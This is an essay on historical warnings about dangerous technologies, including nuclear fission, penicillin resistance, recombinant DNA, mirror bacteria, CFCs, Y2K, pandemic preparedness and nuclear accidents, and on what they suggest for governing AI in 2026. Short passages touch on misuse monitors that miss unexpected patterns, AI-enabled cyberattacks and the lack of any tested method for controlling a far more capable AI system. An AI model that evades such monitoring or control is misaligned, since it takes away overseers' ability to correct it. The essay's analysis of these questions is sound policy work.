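Szilárd had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, while crossing a street in London. If one nuclear reaction released particles that set off several others, the reactions could multiply and release an enormous amount of energy. This was five years before anyone discovered fission, the splitting of the atomic nucleus, and 12 years before the atomic bomb (Bernstein, 1987, *Leo Szilard*).

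In 1934, Szilárd applied for a patent that described a chain reaction carried by uncharged particles, the minimum amount of material it would need, and its possible use in explosives. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*, the British War Office refused to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in February 1936. Szilárd had written to warn the Admiralty about bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones and the foreign powers that might use them. Other scientists took little interest for at least five years.

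In 2015, Katja Grace investigated for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) whether Szilárd had foreseen a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. MIRI's *New report* summarises her findings. Szilárd's predictions were good, but it isn't clear whether he meant his patent to hide the idea or to interest the military, and it did neither.

Secrecy became urgent after the discovery of fission in December 1938. The following spring, Szilárd asked physicists to stop publishing on fission. Some refused because they wanted credit for their discoveries, according to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* in Issues in Science and Technology. Szilárd then suggested that they submit their papers as usual, so that journals could record who had found what and when, and that editors hold back the sensitive ones until it was safe to print them. Some journals adopted this proposal.

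The scheme depended on nearly everyone taking part. In France, Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined to withhold a paper on how many neutrons fission releases, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible. Grace concludes that its publication led several world powers to start weapons programmes. Withholding papers also alerted Soviet physicists. In Leningrad, Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed that fission papers were disappearing from the American journal *Physical Review*, took this as confirmation that a bomb might work, and pressed Moscow harder to take it seriously. Anthropic and OpenAI faced a similar difficulty in December 2026, because announcing the weaknesses in older cryptography showed every other researcher that there was something to find.

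In August 1939 Szilárd helped draft the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt about a German bomb and suggested that the United States pursue one too. Roosevelt set up a committee, but Grace finds no sign that it was why the American project later accelerated. The secrecy probably slowed Germany a little, but that may not have mattered, because the German programme fell far behind for other reasons.

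Even Szilárd, the survey's benchmark for foresight, had modest effects. He was right about the physics and the war, and more than a decade early, but he could not keep the knowledge from spreading.

### Fleming and the misuse of penicillin

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin in 1928, ended his 1945 Nobel lecture by warning that once anyone could buy the drug in a shop, "the ignorant man may easily underdose himself" and make his microbes resistant by exposing them to doses too small to kill them.

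Fleming's warning combined several smaller predictions, which Stewart (2023) examines one at a time in *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk*. Factories would make enough penicillin for everybody, someone would invent a form that patients could swallow, patients would take too little of it, and the surviving bacteria would be resistant. All of this happened. Stewart thinks someone who followed the research closely could have made each prediction fairly easily, but not everyone did. In 1944, a doctor wrote that penicillin was less likely than older drugs to cause resistance, because patients couldn't treat themselves with injections.

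It is hard to say how early Fleming's warning was. The 2020 survey put it more than 20 years ahead of the first documented resistant bacteria, but Stewart, writing for the same organisation, found that researchers had seen resistant infections in 1942, during the first clinical trials. Stewart still credits Fleming with about two decades' notice, because the problem became urgent only in the late 1960s. By then the discovery of new antibiotics had slowed, and more than 80% of infections with *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common bacterium, resisted penicillin. The choice of date matters because, under Korzekwa's formula, replacing twenty years' notice with none would lower the total score by about 3.1 points and move antibiotic resistance from the top of the new cases to near the bottom.

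Governments listened to Fleming. In 1947 the British government consulted him and three other experts. All four agreed that unrestricted sale would be dangerous, and Parliament passed the Penicillin Act to control it. One member objected that restricting something that was neither a poison nor a dangerous drug was a novel step. By 1953 American regulators had made antibiotics available only on prescription, partly because of resistance. These rules were unusual for the time because they limited a drug that was safe for the patient in order to protect other people, most of whom had not yet been harmed.

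In 1949 researchers discovered by accident that antibiotics make farm animals grow faster, which gave the drugs a use that Fleming had not mentioned. The United States licensed medicated feed in 1951. Britain followed in 1953, although members of Parliament seem to have known about the risk, and one asked whether they had all gone mad to want to give penicillin to pigs. A government report did not recommend a partial ban until 1969.

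New antibiotics arrived so quickly in the 1950s that scientists relaxed too, and few people studied resistance. The bacteriologist Mary Barber had tested the effect of restricting antibiotics in a hospital, but hardly anyone took notice. Nobody seems to have measured resistance outside hospitals until 1957.

Resistant bacteria now contribute to more than 35,000 deaths a year in the United States. Stewart thinks Fleming's efforts probably helped, which is plausible, but there is no way to tell how much. The case shows that legislators sometimes act on a scientist's forecast, but also that a law written to address one cause of a harm may do nothing about the next, especially if that cause is profitable.

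### A pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. They did this work on ordinary laboratory benches in the middle of cities, and some of them worried that they might accidentally give a disease-causing bacterium genes that let it resist antibiotics, or give a harmless one genes that cause cancer.

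A group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues to stop certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks, and most complied. In February 1975 a larger group met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and recommended extending the pause. It also proposed a way to match each experiment's precautions to its risk. In June 1976 these proposals became the basis of official guidelines for research funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such work.

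Issues in Science and Technology gives people outside science much of the credit for the success of Asilomar, which people often cite as proof that scientists can govern themselves. On the evening NIH announced its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, held a public hearing on the experiments. A local board then met twice a week through the autumn to question scientists and hear debates, while the city threatened a complete ban if the board could not agree on acceptable rules. The city's February 1977 ordinance went further than the federal guidelines, with a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. Cambridge still became one of the world's centres of biotechnology.

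Korzekwa scored Asilomar at only 5.7, largely because the danger, if real, could have appeared the next day. That also made the danger easier to investigate, because biologists could continue low-risk experiments under the new rules and see what happened. NIH began to loosen the guidelines before the end of the decade. No epidemic of the kind the biologists feared is known to have followed. The precautions may have prevented one, or the biologists may have overestimated the danger. The second explanation probably explains more, since laboratories went on to do vastly more of this work under looser rules.

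### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would be reversed. Such a bacterium could not evolve from existing life, but somebody might eventually build one in a laboratory.

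In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) based its case mainly on how living things recognise one another. Immune systems identify bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice or attack mirror bacteria. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many of the creatures that eat bacteria might leave them alone. Mirror bacteria might still find enough food, because common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have no handedness. In the worst case, they would spread like an invasive species and kill a large share of the world's plants and animals, including people.

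Most of the group was sceptical at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. *Biological risk from the mirror world* reports that the biologist George Church told an interviewer in 2010 that mirror pathogens could not infect us. Church later signed the warning. Such changes of mind make the warning more credible than if it had come from people with no research plans to give up, though they don't prove the danger is real.

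Adamala and colleagues recommended a ban on research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and steps to stop anyone making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They wanted no new limits on individual mirror molecules, which may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. They put prevention first because they thought no cure could work on the necessary scale. Even if hospitals could give patients mirror antibiotics, nobody could treat all the plants and animals in a forest.

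Scientists responded quickly. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would be safe. Some of the organisers wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of no scientist still pursuing it as a goal. That is a change, since BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* reports that the European Union, the United States and China had all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019.

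Official bodies moved more slowly. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders. In February 2026 the World Health Organization judged catastrophic harm plausible and the benefits few (*Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life*). The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, calls for governments to agree on red lines well before anyone can cross them. Experts from several countries, including the president of the European Research Council and the head of a Chinese research institute, have been drafting detailed recommendations through Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*. In mid-2026 the stronger measures, such as a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention or a legal limit on how much of a mirror genome a company may sell, were still only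 ideas.

The hard part is deciding where research should stop. A ribosome is the part of a cell that assembles proteins, and a mirror version would be a long step towards a mirror bacterium. It might also be a cheap way to make mirror medicines, so some scientists want to build one. Sebastian Oehm, who signed the 2024 warning, told BBC Science Focus that the limit should be well short of the final step. If researchers are allowed to do everything except that step, even a small breach of the rules could be a disaster.

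The biochemist David Perrin doubts that the danger is so great. He points to animal studies in which short mirror-image protein fragments provoked strong immune responses, though Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies. Perrin also argues that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness, and that chemists could fairly easily make mirror versions of others. Researchers can settle much of this dispute by testing individual molecules, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, is offering grants for such work. If Perrin is right only about the antibiotics, the warning still stands, because drugs would protect few of the plants and wild animals at risk. Much of the case for the warning would fail, however, if most immune systems turned out to cope well.

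*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that mirror life is ten to 30 years from being created, and The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports an estimated cost of about half a billion dollars. There should be time to prepare, and some people have already started on a defence. In November 2026, researchers at two British universities proposed detecting mirror organisms by adding a fluorescent dye to a sample and measuring which way the emitted light twists. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) notes that they have not tested the method. They can begin with ordinary cells, whose light should twist the opposite way, so they do not need to create mirror organisms to test it.

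### Who was able to stop

The four warnings called for restraint from very different groups of people.

| Case | Who had to hold back | Did the warners do the work themselves? | When they could tell whether they were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szilárd | Every physicist able to publish on fission | Yes | About five years after the first idea, when others discovered fission |
| Fleming | Doctors, patients, drug sellers and farmers | Fleming discovered the drug but did not control its use | Quickly in the laboratory, over decades in the population |
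| Asilomar | A limited number of laboratories, many with the same funder | Yes | Within several years, as safe experiments accumulated |
| Mirror bacteria | A few laboratories with a great deal of money | Some had planned to | Partly, from experiments on molecules, but perhaps never in full |

Restraint worked best where few people had to agree and a funder could enforce it. One refusal was enough to break Szilárd's moratorium, and Fleming's advice depended on the habits of millions of people. Restraint in advanced AI could depend on a few parties or on many. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, so a pause would need about as many signatures as a pause in biology. But once a company publishes a model's weights, controlling how people use the model is more like controlling how they use penicillin.

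It helps when the people giving the warning would also do the dangerous work, because they can stop. But they may go easy on themselves, which is one reason the citizens of Cambridge asked for more than the biologists had offered. AI developers are in this position now, but they would lose far more by stopping than Berg's group did by postponing some experiments. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause after concluding that it might lose its place in the industry if it did.

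Mirror biology is also an easier case than AI because a rule can permit the useful work and forbid the dangerous work. Oehm points out that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are the reverse. AI can't be divided as cleanly, since a model that finds software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. The restraint of mirror biologists is therefore encouraging about scientists in general, but it is only weak evidence that AI companies would give up a dangerous model that was also their best product.

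### The warnings that people forget

Szilárd and Fleming are famous partly because they were right. Korzekwa found cases by searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a reward for good leads, all of which favour warnings that people still talk about. This can make early warnings look much more accurate than they were. For example, if ten of 100 warnings were correct, and people remember eight of those but only nine of the 90 mistakes, nearly half of the warnings they remember will have come true.

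One mistake people remember is *The Population Bomb*, Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book, which predicted that famine would kill hundreds of millions of people in the 1970s. The survey includes it as a case of action based on a highly dubious forecast. It scored 5.99, slightly more than Asilomar. Like Szilárd, Ehrlich warned of a severe and novel danger, had little help from the scientific community and did not expect much feedback along the way. The score measures how early and isolated a warning was, not whether it was correct.

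It is better to judge a warning by its content than to believe it because experts dismissed it or because its author resembles Szilárd. Szilárd's forecast depended on whether some nuclear reaction would release enough neutrons to keep itself going, and physicists had an answer by 1939. Ehrlich's depended on food supplies falling behind population, which could be checked against each year's harvest.

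A correct forecast may be partly luck. H. G. Wells described nuclear weapons in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, three decades before anyone used one. Unlike real nuclear weapons, his bombs were small and burned indefinitely, and AI Impacts isn't sure that he meant the book as a warning. His forecast may stand out partly because readers have little reason to remember novels of that period about weapons that nobody built.

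People can also mistake a successful warning for a false alarm, as some now do with the year-2000 computer bug. A fairer count would start with all the warnings made in a given setting, such as those one journal printed in a particular decade, and follow each to its outcome. The mirror-bacteria warning could be included because it is on record before anyone knows its outcome. But if everyone follows the advice, no mirror bacterium will ever exist, and historians will have to judge the warning from experiments that test parts of it.

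## Learning from governments that acted on forecasts and governments that waited

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria can refuse to make them, but only governments can ban everyone else from doing so. Over the past fifty years, governments have acted on some forecasts of danger, prepared for others with plans that failed when they were needed, and sometimes waited for an accident.

### The ozone layer in date order

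The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) threatened this layer. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they were cheap, stable and not poisonous. But because CFCs are stable, they can drift up unchanged until strong sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. The chlorine survives the reaction, so one CFC molecule can destroy thousands of ozone molecules, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Vienna Convention at 40*.

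Countries adopted the Vienna Convention nearly eight weeks before anyone published the discovery of the ozone hole. People often describe governments as responding to the hole, and AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists the treaty as a result of its discovery. The order matters because it determines how far governments acted on a forecast alone.

| Date | Step | What people had observed by then |
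|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis | No loss of ozone |
| March 1978 | US agencies ban CFCs in most aerosol sprays | No loss of ozone |
| 22 March 1985 | Countries adopt the Vienna Convention | No published evidence of a large loss |
| 16 May 1985 | British scientists report the ozone hole | A large seasonal loss over Antarctica, cause unknown |
| September 1987 | Countries sign the Montreal Protocol | The same hole, with several competing explanations |
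| March 1988 | An international panel confirms the cause | Losses over Antarctica and much of the northern hemisphere, due to CFCs and related chemicals |

In June 1975, before the federal government acted, Johnson Wax, a large maker of aerosol sprays, said it would stop using CFCs, and Oregon banned them in sprays, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. In September 1976, the US National Academy of Sciences supported the hypothesis that CFCs deplete the ozone layer but advised the government to postpone regulation. A month later, the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a phase-out anyway.

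In 1977, Congress made it easier to act on forecasts of ozone damage by lowering the standard of proof. It let the EPA regulate any substance that might "reasonably be anticipated" to affect the ozone layer and endanger health, without having to show that the damage was already happening.

The aerosol ban took effect in stages between October 1978 and April 1979. Many companies had already switched to other propellants or hand pumps. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports that CFC emissions from sprays had fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. The ban exempted essential products, such as some inhaled medicines. It cut CFC use in American aerosols by about 95%, and the country's total CFC consumption by nearly half, according to the Federal Register (1993). The United States made this large cut based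 on a theory, but it chose the use that was easiest to give up. The EPA expected to decide on refrigerators and air conditioners the following year, but the government was still arguing about further controls in 1987.

UNEP's *Vienna Convention Final Act* (1985) records the adoption of the Vienna Convention, which covered research, cooperation and monitoring but required no cuts. UNEP regards it as the first time that nations agreed in principle to tackle a global environmental problem before they felt its effects. Agreeing in principle is easy, and most of the twenty countries that signed were in no hurry to ratify. But the convention gave them a forum for negotiating when they had more reason to.

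That reason came in May 1985, when Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen to about 40% below its 1960s level. Computer models had predicted only small changes for at least another decade. The three scientists suggested that chlorine and extreme cold could explain the loss, but they had not proved it. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) overstates their result by saying they found that CFCs were to blame.

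American and Japanese satellites had been measuring ozone over Antarctica too, but their computers were programmed to discard readings far below what the models predicted. A company that monitors its AI models for misuse could make the same mistake if its software ignores whatever doesn't resemble the misuse its engineers expect.

### Was Montreal a response to the hole?

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, thought the Montreal Protocol was preventive action based on theory. In his Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), he recalled that most scientists treated the ozone hole as an anomaly during the talks. It didn't fit their models and might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements over the middle latitudes, where most people live, had shown no significant ozone loss. David Fahey, one of the scientists who flew a research aircraft into the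 hole in 1987, also remembers several competing theories (E&E News, *How the Montreal Protocol helped save the climate*).

Others give the hole a larger role. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes its discovery as a spur to the protocol, and British Antarctic Survey's *Tributes to ozone hole expert* (2013) goes further, saying the discovery led to the negotiations. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because negotiators could leave an unexplained hole out of their scientific case while voters and ministers worried about it. Benedick also had some reason to present the treaty as an act of foresight. The protocol came after the alarming discovery of the hole, but before anyone had proved the cause or measured any harm to people.

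The evidence was weak enough that some of President Reagan's cabinet opposed a strong treaty on CFCs. Some opponents suggested that people could wear hats and sunglasses instead. In May 1987 Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, which had started out sceptical, estimated that freezing CFC production and then cutting it by 20% would avoid 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits about 100 times the costs. A further 30% cut would save another 78,700 lives and also seemed worth the money. Reagan overruled the opponents in June.

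If the Council's ratio assumed that the theory was correct, the first cut was worth making as long as the theory had more than about a 1% chance of being right. Reagan's advisers therefore only needed to agree that it had at least that small a chance, and didn't have to settle the scientific argument.

In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries promised in the Montreal Protocol to cut certain CFCs to half their 1986 level by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). Six months later an international panel confirmed that CFCs and related chemicals were responsible for ozone loss. It also found that ozone had been thinning over North America, Europe and much of Asia since 1969, which the models had failed to predict. Countries then tightened the schedules and extended the treaty from eight chemicals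 to more than 90. Expert panels regularly reviewed the science under the protocol, so negotiators didn't have to start again each time.

Governments took stricter measures against CFCs as the evidence improved. They banned CFC spray cans on the basis of a theory, agreed to halve production after an unexplained hole was found in the ozone layer, and moved to a full phase-out once they had proof that CFCs were responsible. This gradual approach was risky because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades and chlorine did little visible damage over Antarctica until it passed a threshold. If that threshold had been lower, governments would have acted too late.

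### What the substitutes contributed

The dates only partly support the common explanation that the treaty succeeded because DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, already had profitable substitutes and wanted a law that would force customers to buy them. DuPont had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, and it restarted the research in 1986, the year it came out in favour of international limits. But *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) reports that in 1988 people in the industry did not expect to produce the main substitute for refrigerators on a commercial scale before 1993. DuPont spent more than $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and $45 million in 1989, and by 1989 it was promising to start production by the end of 1990.

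In 1987 DuPont had a head start on CFC substitutes and good reason to think it could win the market for them, but its main substitute was not ready. The treaty prompted much of the remaining work by assuring companies that the market for CFCs would shrink. Thirteen producers pooled their safety testing, and AT&T found that a chemical from citrus fruit could clean circuit boards. Benedick recalls that the treaty's original targets were beyond the best technology available when countries signed.

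The early research still mattered. It was a slow and fairly cheap part of the defence, and companies had done some of it ten years before they needed it.

Many of the chemicals that replaced CFCs do not deplete ozone but do warm the climate, and in 2016 countries agreed to phase those down too. The ozone layer is also recovering slowly and unevenly. ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that the hole reached 10.5 million square miles in September. NOAA (2026), the American agency that helps measure it, attributes the extra loss to weather and says that long-term recovery is on track.

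AI developers have no substitute for their most capable models, whereas companies that used CFCs for cleaning could switch to citrus cleaners. A shop that gave up CFCs could still sell hairspray, but a company that gave up its most capable model would have to sell a less capable one. The comparison works better for narrower dangers, because a DNA supplier that screens its orders can still sell nearly everything it sold before.

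### The year-2000 bug

Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory. On 1 January 2000, a program that read 00 as 1900 would calculate that somebody born in 1965 was −65 years old. It might then stop a pension, charge a century of interest or crash.

The Year 2000 computer bug was far easier to study than the ozone problem. Anyone could test a program by setting a computer's clock forward, and the deadline for repairs was clear. But nobody knew how many programs would fail or how far one failure would spread.

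The research company Gartner forecast that fixing the Y2K bug would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. The US Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion, and the federal government alone spent more than $8 billion. When 2000 arrived, very little happened, and no country lost its power or its banks. A ground station for American spy satellites stopped processing data for several hours. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results about the risk of Down's syndrome.

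Critics, including the Australian economist John Quiggin, point out that countries that spent little on fixing the Y2K bug did about as well as those that spent heavily. Italy, Russia and South Korea worried foreign experts by starting late or doing less, yet none had a disaster. If the bug had been as dangerous as forecast, these countries should have suffered more than the United States did.

Defenders of the spending reply that some of those countries depended less on computers, that many used American software that its makers had already repaired, and that late starters could copy others' fixes. The first argument is more convincing for Russia than for Italy or South Korea. The other two are stronger, because a supplier that repairs an accounting program for its American customers usually repairs it for everyone.

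Both sides are probably right about different parts of the bill. Banks and pension offices ran large programs of their own, and tests showed that many would have failed. Much of the worry about lifts, factory equipment and other machines with small built-in computers turned out to be misplaced, since few of them depended on the year. Waiting to see what broke and then fixing it would often have been cheaper for a small business, but it would have been a bad plan for a bank.

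### Telling prevention from a false alarm

When prevention succeeds, no harm occurs, so the effort looks unnecessary afterwards. This is called the preparedness paradox. Voters already seem to give little weight to preparedness spending, and the paradox gives politicians another reason to expect no thanks for prevention. It also makes false alarms hard to recognise, because no harm occurs in either case.

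The best evidence of whether a danger was real comes from people who did not prepare for it. Suppose that a real danger would give each unprepared organisation a 20% chance of a serious failure. If 20 unprepared organisations all come through safely, either the danger was smaller than that or they were very lucky, because the chance of no failures is only about 1%. This assumes that the organisations were independent and really unprotected. If all 20 used the same program and it had the fault, they would all fail or all survive together, so their survival would count as one piece of evidence, with an 80% chance of happening even if the danger was real. If the supplier had already fixed the program, their survival would not be evidence about the danger at all. Comparisons between countries after 2000 have both problems.

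To find out whether repairing a date-related fault prevented a crash, engineers can keep an unrepaired copy of the system and run it past the date when the fault is expected to appear. If the copy crashes and the repaired system doesn't, the repair prevented a crash. The test doesn't show how much harm the crash would have done, which depends on how quickly staff could have fixed it.

Scientists can't observe an atmosphere in which CFC production kept growing, but they can calculate what would have happened, because they know how chlorine destroys ozone and can measure both. The EPA estimates that the Montreal Protocol prevents about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. That figure depends on a model, but people have checked the model's main steps.

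AI defences could produce similar evidence if their builders planned for it. A company can test the same model with and without its filter. A government that introduces DNA screening in stages can compare suppliers that have it with suppliers that don't yet. A catastrophe is unlikely in either group, so the government would have to count something more common, such as how many disguised test orders each supplier shipped. The counting has to start before the defence is in place, because there may be no unprotected group left afterwards.

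### The best-prepared countries of 2019

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on how ready they were for an outbreak. The average score was 40.2 out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5, Britain came second with 77.9, and New Zealand came 35th.

COVID-19 appeared within months. Chatham House, a British policy institute, gives an official toll of more than 7 million deaths and estimates of 19 to 36 million including uncounted deaths. More than a million Americans died. Britain also did badly despite its high score. New Zealand closed its borders, nearly eliminated the virus for a time and had a far lower death rate than either country.

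Early studies found that a country's score on the index did little to predict how it fared, and in some of them the countries with better scores had more deaths. A 2022 study in *The Lancet* compared 177 countries and found no meaningful link between infection rates and the index or similar measures. Trust was a better predictor, with lower infection rates where more people trusted the government and one another.

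Some of the index's poor record came from flawed data. Countries with good laboratories find more of their cases, and rich countries have more old people, who were more likely to die from the virus. In 2023 Ledesma and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the index, used estimates of all excess deaths, adjusted for age, and found that countries with higher scores did better on average. This is a fairer test than counting reported deaths, but the ranking is still an unreliable guide to individual countries, since the top-ranked country did so poorly.

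The index mostly counted things a country had, such as laboratories, laws and written plans. It could not measure whether leaders would use them in time or whether people would follow the advice. Britain's main plan was for influenza, and its public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. A similar index for AI could easily repeat the mistake by giving points for an AI safety institute or an emergency plan without using drills and simulated attacks to check whether either works.

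Several countries that had been through the 2003 SARS outbreak or a later outbreak moved quickly against COVID-19 in 2020, using systems they had built since. The failures of other pandemic plans are a reason to test plans and make them suit more than one kind of germ, rather than to abandon planning.

### Two nuclear accidents

Governments rarely act early on a forecast, so many people who worry about AI expect them to move only after a warning event, meaning an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger danger clear. People often call this a warning shot, though AI Impacts notes that some writers reserve that term for a global catastrophe that makes people take even worse ones seriously. Two nuclear accidents show how differently warning events can turn out.

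On 28 March 1979, a cooling failure and a series of operator errors partly melted a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The radiation caused no measurable harm, but about 140,000 people temporarily left their homes. A film about a similar accident had come out 12 days earlier. A presidential commission recommended reforms, the regulator tightened training and emergency planning, and the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share the results. AI Impacts cautions that safety rules were already getting stricter and companies had already cancelled many planned reactors, so the accident sped up existing trends.

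Other governments sent observers and reviewed their own plants, but they signed no treaty. The accident had harmed nobody abroad, and the United States could correct the faults by itself.

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and spread radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet government kept quiet. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation, and the Soviets admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed them. About 30 people died within three months. The World Health Organization has estimated that roughly 9,000 more would die of cancer, though others dispute the figure.

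Within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, countries adopted two binding conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). One requires a government to tell others quickly about an accident whose effects may cross borders, and the other sets out how countries can get help after an accident. The agency already had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was already a member. Without the agency, governments would first have had to agree on who should host the talks.

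Countries agreed on the conventions quickly, partly because nobody had to close or rebuild a reactor to comply. The conventions deal with what happens after an accident. Countries did not adopt a treaty on the safety of the plants themselves until 1994. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl and led to a non-binding action plan.

A warning event can also push people towards the wrong response. AI Impacts gives the example of mad cow disease. In the years after people began to catch it, opposition to genetically modified crops rose sharply in Europe and supermarkets removed them, although the disease had nothing to do with those crops.

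### When a warning brings action

The American political scientist John Kingdon explained such differences with three streams that usually run separately. In the problem stream, something convinces officials that a condition needs attention. In the solution stream, specialists work on proposals, often for years before anyone asks for them. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and pressure from interest groups. When all three come together, a policy window opens, and people with a proposal ready can get it adopted. Windows tend to close quickly as attention moves elsewhere.

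The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 made the problem urgent when UNEP already had a treaty framework ready and chemical companies knew roughly where to look for substitutes. Political support came last, with DuPont's change of mind in 1986 and Reagan's decision in 1987. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 created a smaller opportunity for government action. Governments founded AI safety institutes and held a summit at Bletchley Park in England, but the summit produced only a non-binding declaration.

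Kingdon's account is easier to apply after a law passes than before, because someone can always say afterwards that the streams had met. It is more useful as advice to have a proposal finished before the policy window opens.

A comparison of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19 found five conditions that make a treaty more likely after a warning event.

| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Ozone hole | COVID-19 |
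|---|---|---|---|---|
| An existing institution can lead the talks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a weak one |
| The cause is clear | Yes | Yes | Not until 1988 | No, its origin is disputed |
| The harm crosses borders | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Political interests line up | No | Yes | By mid-1987 | Only briefly |
| A solution is ready | Yes, a national one | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Result | National reform | Two conventions in five months | Binding cuts in just over two years | A treaty in 2025, with no power of enforcement and without the United States |

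These cases were hand-picked because they are well documented and come up often in debates about AI. Four cases are too few to show which of the five conditions matter, especially since Chernobyl meets all of them. The ozone hole is a partial exception, because countries agreed on cuts before the cause was certain and before the main substitutes were for sale. This suggests that strength on some conditions can make up for weakness on others.

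Chatham House reaches similar conclusions from a different set of crises. After the 2008 financial crash, central banks and finance ministries could act fast because they already existed, understood what was happening and had all been hit at once. In May 2017, the malicious software WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks as a result, but little changed internationally because no institution was responsible for making changes. The overlap between the two lists is encouraging, though both rest on cases chosen after their outcomes were known.

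### How AI measures up in late 2026

None of the five conditions fully holds for AI as of December 2026.

The clearest gap is in institutions. Several countries have technically skilled AI safety institutes, and governments meet at summits, but no body combines the expertise, membership and treaty-drafting experience that the IAEA had in 1986. Creating such a body after a disaster could take years.

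AI's role is easier to establish in some events than in others. Investigators traced the July break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI's models. In a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the speed at which the code changed was a clear sign of AI. When *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, discussed a July 2026 cyberattack that disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, investigators had not confirmed whether AI played a part. A pandemic would be much harder to trace. The essay points out that the attackers might have used an open-weight model or spread their questions over many accounts, and that an AI company may not have kept the conversations or may prefer to hide them. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and the possibility that a chatbot was involved would make a pandemic's origin even harder to establish.

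Serious AI harm could easily cross borders, as fraud and hacking already do. A pandemic would reach every major power, which makes a shared response more likely. A cyberattack by one government on another could make one less likely, because people in the attacked country would be angry with the attacker and might want more AI for their own armed forces.

Political interests are not currently aligned on limiting AI. Chatham House describes progress on binding international rules as stalled and thinks it will probably take a major crisis to change that. The United States and China each fear falling behind the other, and AI companies have far more to lose from limits than DuPont had from limits on CFCs once it expected to sell the replacement.

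Some solutions are ready or nearly ready. Detailed proposals exist for governments to require DNA suppliers to screen orders, adopt post-quantum cryptography faster and make companies report near misses. Governments have far fewer prepared options for a loss of control over AI. They could order a pause, but there is no agreed way to verify one and no tested method for controlling a system much more capable than today's.

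*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* concludes that there may be no event that leads to an adequate response. Such an event would have to come early enough, be sudden and shocking, surprise people, look like AI's fault, and turn people against further AI development. A pandemic would probably not turn people against AI development, because doctors would want AI's help to fight it. Cyberattacks may not lead to an adequate response either, because companies argue that defenders need the same models, and people may get used to attacks that worsen gradually.

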